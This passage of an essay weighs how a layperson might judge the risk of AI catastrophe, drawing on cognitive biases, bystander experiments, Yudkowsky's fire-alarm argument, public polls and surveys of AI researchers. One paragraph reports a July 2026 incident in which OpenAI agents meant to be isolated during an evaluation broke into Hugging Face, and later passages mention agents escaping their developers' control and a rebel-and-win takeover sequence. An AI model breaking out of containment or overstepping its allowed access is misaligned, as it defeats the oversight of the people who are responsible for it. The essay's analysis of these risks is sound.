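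Failed predictions of doom look like a better reference class for a layperson, because she can use it without knowing anything about technology. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, the podcasters Collins and Collins compare accurate and inaccurate doomsday predictions and suggest that fears about AI may be misplaced. But this class is filtered in the same way as inventions, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. If the class includes large but lesser disasters, some predictions came true. In February 2020, some people put the chance that covid would be a disaster at around 90%, and they were right. The schoolteacher would have to say whether the AI researchers are more like those people or more like preachers who predicted the date of the Last Judgement.

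### Normalcy bias and status quo bias

Most people who expect the future to resemble the past have not counted past cases. Disaster researchers find that people who receive a warning often underrate the chance of the disaster and its likely effects, and look for an ordinary explanation of what they see or hear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed survivors of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center and found that they had waited about six minutes on average before starting down the stairs. Many had first collected their things or talked to colleagues about what was happening. Some of this delay was reasonable, since people were trying to find out what had happened. The interviews left out everyone who waited too long and died.

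Those people could smell smoke or feel the building move. A schoolteacher who hears a lecture has much weaker signs, so she may be even readier to assume the danger won't happen. The research shows that people feel things are normal in emergencies too, so the feeling is poor evidence that there is no emergency. It doesn't show that she is wrong, because most alarms are false.

Status quo bias is a related tendency that concerns choices rather than beliefs. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked students to imagine that they had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and had to choose among several investments. Some students read that the money came as cash. Others read that the uncle had already put much of it into one of the investments, and that changing would cost next to nothing. More students chose an investment when the uncle had already chosen it.

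A later study found a large effect outside the classroom. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60% ranked their current combination first, and only 6% preferred the unreliable service that other customers had, although it was 30% cheaper. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% ranked their own combination first, and only 6% wanted the reliable one at a 30% higher price. Some customers had probably bought equipment or formed habits to suit the service they had, but this probably does not explain the whole difference.

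The status quo is less clear when the choice concerns AI. If a person thinks of it as a world without machines more capable than humans, status quo bias would make her want to stop companies from building them. If she thinks of it as companies building whatever they like, the bias would make her leave them alone. So status quo bias, unlike normalcy bias, need not lead to dismissal.

### Rules that are nearly always right

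Someone can also know all this and still decide that "it will be fine" is a good bet. "Heuristics That Almost Always Work," Alexander's 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, discusses bets of this kind. In one example, a security guard stops checking the noises he hears at night because they always turn out to be the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it would be right just as often. The essay also lists "This potential threat won't destroy the world" as a heuristic of this kind.

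In the essay's longest story, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest vulcanologists sometimes tell her that the lava looks odd. Members of a secret cult always reassure her, because they consult a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who were right, so five hundred years later only cultists advise her successor. When the lava changes colour and the earth shakes, they check the rock again, and the eruption kills everyone.

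The cultists were right in almost every year, but the chance of at least one eruption in five hundred years is about 39%. The heuristic's success in any one year is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should keep watching the volcano. The public also hears repeated warnings about AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, estimates that safety concerns have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on large AI experiments. Each time, the alarm has died down and the world has carried on, which makes the next alarm easier to ignore, but none of those episodes tested whether a far more capable system would be safe.

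Alexander calls it a great rock and says that anyone who is often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas should cherish it. But he worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts were only consulting the same rock. If the schoolteacher expects no catastrophe because there has never been one, she shouldn't become more confident when a columnist reassures her for the same reason.

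### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

Cowen (2023) makes a more interesting argument than the appeal to burden of proof. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he says that most Americans have spent their whole lives in a bubble "outside of history", in physical safety and without radical technological change. He expects AI to end that. He is reassured by earlier history, because people adopted fire, the printing press and fossil fuels without knowing where these would lead, and on the whole were better off for it.

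The argument is that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, and nobody, including AI researchers, can foresee the long-run effects of AI. On this view, the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. People who argue themselves into thinking otherwise have been misled by how much easier some stories are to tell. It is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which everything blows up is shorter and simpler than one about how a transformed society would hold together. So the more someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, whatever the future will be like.

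This is a better reason to distrust the lecture than the schoolteacher's memory of the ancient astronauts. Her memory shows that she can be fooled, but Cowen's asymmetry explains why she might be fooled into believing in catastrophe in particular. In terms of Bayes' rule, a case for catastrophe would sound convincing to her whether or not catastrophe was coming.

Cowen also answers people who say they would not board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability is ending anyway. In his view, a country that gives up AI will face an uncertain future without its benefits, and perhaps with China in the lead. He adds that AI might help against other threats to humanity's survival. He doesn't conclude that nobody should work on safety, and he has funded some of that work himself.

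Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes people who reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He estimated a 33% chance of human extinction from AI, so he thought things would probably go well, but he objected to giving uncertainty as the reason.

Alexander tried three ways of making Cowen's argument work. In the first, the base rate of human extinction is very low and nobody has strong enough evidence to move away from it. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but nobody would apply a base rate of zero and stop worrying. The second version reassures by splitting probability equally over a list of outcomes. If there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, it has a 1% chance. But by that method, anyone could lower the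 chance that the aliens kill us by listing more things they might want, such as buying uranium or converting us to their religion. The last version gives any claim that nobody can prove a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the early weeks of covid, when some doctors treated the lack of studies showing spread between people as a reason to relax.

None of these three versions takes up the asymmetry between stories, which I think is the best part of the essay. But the asymmetry supports only half of Cowen's conclusion. It gives a person a reason to leave her credence unchanged after hearing a case for catastrophe, though it gives her no reason to think that credence should have been low. To show that it should have been low, Cowen needs either the claim that every specific scenario is unlikely or the record of the printing press. The claim about scenarios is not enough, because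 many different scenarios could end in extinction, just as many could end well. Relying on the printing press raises all the difficulties of using a reference class.

Alexander's own rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This is another equal split, so it also has the problem of depending on how the question lists the answers. He didn't use the rule for AI. His 33% came from thinking about the arguments, which someone who declines to assess them can't do.

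Cowen's point about the plane is about choices, and the starship story doesn't refute it. A person who puts the risk at 33% and agrees that the old stability is over could still want AI companies to go more slowly, and so could someone who puts the risk at 1%.

### Success by default, failure by default

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, the AI safety researcher Langosco (2023) explains why people keep talking past each other here by distinguishing two kinds of situation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. Modern aviation is a default-success scenario. Accidents are rare, and one usually takes several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a misunderstanding on the radio and a pilot who skips part of the checklist. Writing an unfamiliar computer program is a default-failure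 scenario. The program usually crashes the first time it runs, and if the programmer fixes the bug, a second bug is still enough to crash it.

Uncertainty is a reason to expect failure in some situations but not in others. A passenger who doesn't understand aeroplanes has no reason to expect a crash, but a company whose security engineers don't understand the system they protect has good reason to expect a break-in. Langosco thinks failure is the default when people try something for the first time or when a competent adversary is working against them, and he says both conditions apply to AGI.

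A small formula shows what is at stake. Let $m$ be a person's confidence that her reasoning about AI is sound, let $p_r$ be the probability of catastrophe that the reasoning gives, and let $p_d$ be the probability she would fall back on if the reasoning turned out to be worthless:

$$P = m \, p_r + (1 - m) \, p_d$$

Suppose the reasoning gives 90% and she is 50% confident in it. If things go well by default, with a $p_d$ of 1%, her credence is 45.5%. If they go badly by default, with a $p_d$ of 80%, it is 85%. So a sceptic who tells an alarmed person to be humbler and lower her estimate is assuming that $p_d$ is low, and humility alone doesn't show that. The schoolteacher has declined to rely on any reasoning about AI, so her $m$ is zero and her credence is $p_d$.

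Langosco accepts that doubts about a model should usually pull very high estimates down. In his own sketch, he imagines concrete futures, arrives at a 99% chance of extinction, and lowers it to 90% to allow for surprises. But he bases the reduction on specific good surprises, such as regulation that gives people ten more years or faster progress in understanding how AI systems work. He thinks surprises about the technology itself would mostly make things worse.

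The best arguments for the other default are in the replies to his post. One commenter pointed out that nearly all the technologies people make for profit turn out between "somewhat fine" and "very good", with rare exceptions such as leaded petrol, and that companies have a strong commercial incentive to make AI useful and therefore safe. The commenter left out nuclear bombs because people built them to kill, which is reasonable but is also a decision about which past cases resemble AI.

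Another commenter, titotal, wrote that a catastrophe requires four steps: people build the AI systems, the systems rebel, they win, and they kill or enslave everyone. Titotal argued that to believe in a 90% chance of catastrophe, one has to be about 97% sure of each step, given the ones before it. Langosco objected that the steps are not independent. Titotal replied that if a triathlete has a 95% chance of finishing the swim, a 96% chance of then finishing the cycling, and a 99% chance of then finishing the run, the chance of finishing the race is 90%, even though a fit person will do better at all three. Langosco conceded the point, but they still disagreed about which step was least likely. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build far-superhuman AI within about thirty years, while titotal thought the systems were unlikely to defeat humanity.

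A layperson with no view on the four steps might give each of them 50% and get a 6% chance of catastrophe. But she could just as well list what has to happen for things to go well. Researchers have to learn how to control such systems, every developer has to use what they learn, the controls have to withstand people who want to remove them, and they have to keep working as the systems improve. At 50% each, the chance that all four happen is 6%, which leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. Whether she gets 6% or 94% depends on which outcome she treats as the default.

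A commenter called blueberry suggested that so many people treat disaster as that outcome because most of our experience is of systems that have been sturdy for a long time. We assume that a stranger is not a psychopath, and we are almost always right. Since it is easy to think of an AI as a sort of person, people may trust it in the same way without noticing. This is a guess, but it would explain why "things usually work out" doesn't feel like an assumption.

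### Borrowing "AI as normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* gives reasons for expecting continuity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

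Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades because what a system can do in a laboratory reaches the world in stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then decide whether to use the products and change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks appear when someone deploys AI, not when someone develops it, which gives people many chances to intervene. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, even an AI that improves itself doesn't escape human control just by becoming cleverer.

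These are claims about how the world works, and people can argue about them. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, at least at first, but says it does not follow that AI is in the same class as past technologies. It even considers Narayanan and Kapoor closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It disagrees with them about whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

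An incident in July 2026 tested the claim about outside limits. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack did not depend on any customer adopting the agents, which is some evidence against the view that risks appear at deployment. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, which is roughly how institutions deal with accidents involving normal technologies. Each side can cite the incident as support, and a layperson can't judge which side it supports more.

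She can still accept the conclusion without weighing the case for it, and many people have put it in a simpler form. Alberto's *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology* is subtitled "Stop worrying about the AI apocalypse". Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) applies the phrase "normal technology" to the way people are taking up generative AI, which he finds so ordinary that it is boring. He may be right, but how people adopt today's chatbots is a much narrower subject than whether later systems will stay under control.

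Several things get lost on the way, including the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. A median outcome is compatible with a large risk. If 70% of possible futures were normal in their sense and 30% ended in catastrophe, the median future would still be normal. They have also argued since 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy (their essay is listed in *At a glance*).

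The time limit is also lost. Their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. The schoolteacher's grandchildren may live well beyond the period the essay covers.

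Their recommendations also tend to get left out. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to harms that nobody foresaw. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, takes the thesis to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature. The thesis does oppose drastic measures, but a reader who stops there might conclude that nothing needs doing. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan denied that "normal" means "nothing to see here." He listed existential threats among the valid worries and said he was glad that people were researching them.

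Someone who borrows only the phrase "normal technology" also loses the ability to notice when the thesis fails. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and a reader who follows their reasoning can check them and change her mind. The borrower has no predictions to check, so she is relying on a fixed answer, though a better-worded one than those on Alexander's rocks.

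The schoolteacher declines to assess arguments, whether they come in frightening lectures or reassuring essays, which makes her borrowing from this essay harder to defend. If she accepts it because computer scientists wrote it, she is deferring to two of them after hearing others say the opposite. Many people who think of AI as just another technology have probably never read Narayanan and Kapoor, or any argument at all. They have picked up the idea from conversations and headlines, as what sensible people seem to believe.

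## Going by what most people seem to think

Hardly anyone who goes along with the majority has looked up a poll. People form an impression of what most others believe from what they hear, what they don't hear, and how those around them behave. This impression is their perceived mainstream opinion, and it may differ from what polls find. The schoolteacher could form hers by noticing that the news has never announced a coming catastrophe, or that nobody she knows seems alarmed.

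### "I would have heard about it by now"

She tells her sister about the lecture, and her sister says that if AI were really going to kill everyone, they would have heard about it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg titled a 2011 chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, and in a column for the Illinois Times he calls this reasoning the "no news shortcut".

The shortcut often works. If you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't, and a fan who hears nothing about a trade can assume the star player is still on the team. But Goldberg also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen significantly over the past two decades, though it had, because he was sure he would have heard about it.

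Bayes' rule shows why the shortcut works for the tower and not for poverty. Suppose the schoolteacher gives a claim a credence of 20%, or odds of 1:4. If the claim is true, there is a 95% chance that she would have heard about it, and if it is false, there is a 5% chance that she would have heard a mistaken report. Hearing nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 5/95, which lowers her credence to about 1.3%. If a true claim had only a 30% chance of reaching her, the ratio would be 70/95 and her credence would fall only to about 16%. So anyone who uses the shortcut needs to estimate how well their news covers the subject, which Goldberg's friend got wrong by assuming that falling poverty makes headlines.

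Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the conditions that Goldberg thinks such a belief must meet. There must be a source that covers the subject and is reliable enough that it would probably discover the fact and report it. The source must have had enough time to do so, and must not have reported it. The person must also be in a position to receive any report.

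In 2010, the sister's remark would have failed on reliability. A small group was already making the case for AI catastrophe, but hardly any general newspaper covered it, so readers could infer very little from the lack of coverage. In October 2026, the remark fails on silence, since the schoolteacher has seen the subject on Sunday-morning television. If her sister still stands by it, she must mean that they would have heard if the danger were *established*, perhaps because governments would have announced it or every scientist would be saying so.

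That version has trouble with reliability too. Reporters can't observe a future event the way they can look at a tower, so they can only report what researchers expect, and the researchers disagree. The people who know most about the newest systems work for companies that keep some of that knowledge private. Most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima, so a well-informed reader who reasoned in July 1945 that she would have heard of such a bomb would have been wrong.

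Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if a source can be counted on to supply good evidence of whatever is true, then having no good evidence for a claim is itself good evidence that the claim is false. The schoolteacher has seen nothing in the news that settles that an AI catastrophe is coming, so by this rule she should conclude that it isn't. But she has also seen nothing that settles that it isn't coming, and a demonstration that advanced AI will stay under control would surely have made the front page, so she should also conclude that it is. Since she can't conclude both, her news sources must not cover this question as completely as the rule requires. Pedersen and Kallestrup allow for such exceptions, and suggest that arithmetic may be a subject in which nobody could hope for coverage that complete.

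The sister's remark also depends on which news she follows. Goldberg cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on "partisan coverage filtering", the bias that arises when someone's preferred source covers the news selectively. He imagines a devotee of Fox News who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he hasn't seen them on Fox. Goldberg says that people who use the shortcut in such cases keep believing what they already believed. If the sister's news is filtered in this way, she has fallen back on her prior, probably with more confidence than before, because she thinks the news has confirmed it.

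### Other people's calm

The schoolteacher can also look at how people behave. Her neighbours are repainting their house, her bank sells thirty-year mortgages, and people at choir practice mention AI only to complain about customer service. She thinks they would not be this calm if the danger were real.

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people interpret each other's calm. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, white smoke began coming through a wall vent and slowly thickened, while the researchers watched through a one-way mirror to see who would report it.

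Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors whom the researchers had told to seem unconcerned. The researchers also ran eight groups of three ordinary students. If each student had acted as people did when alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups ($1 - 0.25^3$). But someone did so in only three of the eight. In the other five, the students kept filling out their questionnaires even when the smoke made them cough.

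The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is uneasy, doesn't want to look panicky, and glances at the others to see how they are reacting. The others are doing the same, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes there is nothing to worry about. Students who had stayed in the room later told the researchers they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

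Eight groups is a small sample, but psychologists have repeated this kind of experiment many times. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation ($g = -0.35$). This effect is modest, and much smaller than the smoke experiment suggests.

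It was also weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. In an experiment that Fischer and three co-authors published in 2005, participants saw a man start to get violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% did when another supposed participant sat with them. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise a real emergency faster and more clearly when it is dangerous, which makes them more agitated and readier to act.

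People reacted to the large attacker because they could see him and had no doubt what he was doing. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than any assault, but nobody can see it, and people disagree about whether it is coming. In that respect it is closer to the smoke, where the calm of others affected people most, so calm about AI is not strong evidence that there is no danger. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments put people in emergencies that lasted minutes rather than years, and most of them measured whether people would help somebody else.

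The meta-analysis also suggests that the schoolteacher would learn more by asking her neighbours what they think about AI than by watching them paint. The effect was smaller when the bystanders knew each other, and smaller when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were actors told to be passive. Friends can ask each other what they make of the smoke, but strangers filling in questionnaires usually don't.

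Even if nobody were hiding their opinions, calm behaviour would be poor evidence of calm opinions. A neighbour who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% still has to paint the house, so a street where most residents are seriously worried would look much like one where nobody is. So the schoolteacher should learn very little about her neighbours' opinions from watching them, and even less about AI.

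### Waiting for an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky built an argument about AI around the smoke experiment. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Soares now runs and has worried about AI catastrophe for much longer than most people. He was writing mainly for researchers and others who thought AI safety work could wait until the danger was nearer.

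He starts by observing that smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. He can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people sit still in front of smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. He thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He concludes that people who see smoke hesitate because they worry that others believe something different, and that they mistake this worry for doubt about the fire.

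He then argues that AI will produce plenty of smoke but no alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they built the first aeroplane that flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction with uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong about it, everyone else will know even less, and will feel as uncertain a few months before it arrives as they did decades before.

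Any sign that does appear will also be open to argument. Yudkowsky thinks the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly showed that a machine could play excellent chess without much general intelligence, though some people had expected such a win to mean that general machine intelligence was coming closer. Someone can always say the same about the next achievement, and will sometimes be right, so he expects people to disagree about every sign until the finished system exists.

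His explanation of the smoke experiment is open to question. If the students had only been afraid of looking foolish, they would have kept believing there was a fire, but many seem to have persuaded themselves that the smoke was steam. They may have made up this excuse afterwards. Or the others' calm may have changed what they believed, which would be sensible if the others had known something about the ventilation.

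One reader objected that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood, and suggested picking some advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one, and training people to react when it happens. Yudkowsky would probably answer that people who can agree on a sign and a response beforehand hardly need the sign, since they could start responding now. Another reader wrote that he feels *more* awkward leaving when an alarm rings than reacting to smoke, and normally stays where he is.

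It still matters whether the schoolteacher doubts the fire or fears embarrassment, and Yudkowsky offers a way to tell. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feels too uncertain to act. He asks that person to imagine that everyone on Earth also put the chance at 50% and thought it right to adopt a certain policy in response. If acting now feels quite different, the uncertainty was not really about AI. The schoolteacher can run this test on her letter to her representative without judging any technical arguments. If she would post it at once in a town where everyone was writing one, her credence was already high enough, and she has held back because she thought she would be the only person writing.

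The test is limited, since a person might find it easier to post the letter in the imagined town because she takes the whole town's agreement as evidence. If she has declined to assess the arguments, doing so may not be a mistake, depending on what the majority thinks and whether there is reason to expect the majority to be right.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. People objected that the poll had first asked two leading questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov asked another 1,000 people without those questions. This time AI was one of nine possible causes of extinction, and respondents could first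 say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. One in ten did, but the share who were concerned was again 46%.

AI ranked fifth among the nine causes. Two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and as many said this about a world war. The figure was 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. Below AI were an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). Someone who first thinks seriously about an alien invasion when a pollster mentions it, and answers "somewhat concerned", has hardly formed a view about it. Some of the 46% who were concerned about AI probably answered in the same way.

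Before naming any cause, YouGov asked in the same poll about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. More were concerned about its end by nuclear war, though that can't be more likely than the human race ending at all. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific, vivid event more probable than a broader one that includes it, so naming any cause can raise concern about it.

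YouGov (2025) found that 37% were concerned in March 2025, down from 46% in 2023, and that 43% were concerned in June. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but the rise is less certain because the June poll had a margin of error of about four points. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by political outlook. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less concerned over those three years, the national figure must now be above the 46% of 2023.

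The highest figure comes from a different pollster, which asked a different question. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

| Date | What people were concerned about | Very or somewhat concerned |
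|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | 46% |
| March 2025 | AI causing the end of the human race | 37% |
| June 2025 | AI causing the end of the human race | 43% |
| 2026 | AI causing the end of the human race | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| September 2026 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% |

The last row doesn't show a 30-point rise since June 2025, because "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end of". Somebody who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could easily be somewhat concerned about the first and not very concerned about the second. Humanity could also survive a threat to its survival. And the question leaves open who is behind the threat. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents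 acting on their own. Only the second is close to what the schoolteacher heard in the lecture.

Questions about AI in general show a different pattern. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. So general unease about AI hardly moved in the period when fear of extinction fell. Over roughly the same time that Pew's figure was flat, the share of people who told YouGov that AI will have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Someone who wants to know what people think about AI could use any of these polls.

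The schoolteacher can't get a credence from any of the polls above, because "somewhat concerned" is not a probability. When pollsters asked about likelihood, the answers again depended on the form of the question. Two thirds of adults chose "not at all likely" on Rethink Priorities' verbal scale, but in YouGov's second poll in April 2023, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. If she wanted to agree with most people in 2023, she could have found one survey in which most people dismissed the idea and another in which the public was almost evenly divided.

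Going by the majority gives a clearer answer about what to do, because most people favoured caution in both 2023 and 2026, whatever the majority believed about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the experts calling for a pause, and 60% when it also gave the critics' side. Fewer than half of people were concerned about extinction at the time. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

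Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that any general panic about AI would be a coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on trivial dangers. The concern these polls recorded in September 2026 doesn't fit that description well, because it came after warnings about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. He has not been wrong so far on his more important point, that AI has no fire alarm. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and the 73% would have to know about one another before they could serve as one.

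### Whether most people would know

Suppose the schoolteacher does find out what most people think. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is a good guide. Say that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the right one, and that they choose independently. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

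$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 60%, this comes to about 65%. If $p$ is 50%, it is 50%, and if $p$ is 40%, it is about 35%. The effect grows with the number of voters. If a thousand people are each right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If they are each right 45% of the time, the majority will almost always be wrong.

This is a good argument for trusting a crowd on how many sweets are in a jar, when each person has looked at the jar. But nearly everyone in a national poll about AI is a layperson like the schoolteacher. If their $p$ is 50%, as she fears hers is, adding more of them doesn't make the majority more reliable. And if something about the subject misleads laypeople (such as Cowen's point that stories of destruction are easier to tell, or the tendency to assume that tomorrow will be like today), their $p$ may be below 50%, and a larger majority would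 be stronger evidence that the majority is wrong.

The independence condition is even more doubtful. People form their opinions of AI from the same few headlines, and from each other. In the smoke-filled room, three people who could see one another's faces did worse than one person alone, although three independent observers should have done better. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked its questions, people across the country had just heard the same warnings about rogue AI agents. The 73% may therefore be closer to one independent observation than to hundreds.

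She could reply that the public doesn't judge the arguments either, and only repeats what it has heard from people who can. Majority opinion could then be some evidence, just as most people are right about the distance to the sun without having measured it. But if this is her reason, she is trusting the experts, and she would do better to look up their opinion herself than to rely on a national poll, which reflects it less accurately.

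### Misjudging the majority

A person who goes by what most people seem to think can also misjudge what most people think. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. In all four studies, people underestimated how positive others were about AI. Those who thought others disliked AI were less willing to use it themselves, partly because they saw it as riskier and expected less from it.

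Those experiments were about adopting AI as a tool, so they may not show that people who go by perceived mainstream opinion lean toward fear of catastrophe. People can like a tool and fear where it is heading. In April 2023, YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them. Someone who thinks the public is gloomier about AI tools than it is might still underestimate how much the public worries about extinction.

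On other subjects, people do underestimate how much others worry. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber reported in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major policies against climate change, while Americans on average guessed 37% to 43%. Like AI catastrophe, climate change is a slow and disputed danger, and you can't tell by looking at people who worries about it. But climate change has been a party-political issue for decades, so people may judge the other side's voters by its politicians. If people make the same error about AI, someone who goes by her impression of the majority will lean toward dismissing the danger, even though the majority in the Quinnipiac poll is concerned. The climate result makes this plausible, but it doesn't measure what people think others believe about AI.

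Someone who judges public opinion by her acquaintances learns only what her acquaintances think, even if she reads them perfectly. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. A retired schoolteacher would probably conclude that most people aren't worried if she went by her choir, and that most people are if she asked the pupils she taught in her last years at work.

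Liberals and conservatives have since moved apart in how concerned they are about AI. Suppose the schoolteacher's friends are mostly liberal and her sister's are mostly conservative, and that both groups answer as liberals and conservatives do nationally. In 2023, each sister would have found that slightly fewer than half of her friends were concerned, so going by the majority would have left them both unworried. In 2026, the schoolteacher would find that 61% of her friends are concerned, and her sister would find 44%. Going by the majority would now make the schoolteacher worried and leave her sister unworried, even if they had watched the same programme about AI.

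## Going by surveys of experts

Polls of the public gave the schoolteacher no probability to adopt, but surveys of AI researchers do, because the researchers were asked for one. The best known of these surveys produced the 5% that Kestin and Soares compared with their Harvard audience's answers. She could adopt that figure and stop worrying about whether the lecture was any good, but other surveys give different numbers, so she has to choose.

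### The people who write the papers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers invited people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The survey asked a random subset of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who answered this question was 5%.

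The 85% of invitees who didn't respond might think differently. If worried researchers were more willing to respond, the figure is too high. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid this bias, and when they looked for signs of it, they found none that would change the results much. They also point out that low response rates are normal for surveys with long invitation lists. Still, nobody can rule out the bias completely without knowing what the people who didn't respond think. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, later wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their method because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate it.

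AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the details. The researchers invited 19,874 people who had published at the same venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) answered. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question was 10%. A schoolteacher who relied on the latest published survey would have believed 5% in August 2026 and 10% a month later, though the second figure was already more than 18 months old.

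### The median and the mean

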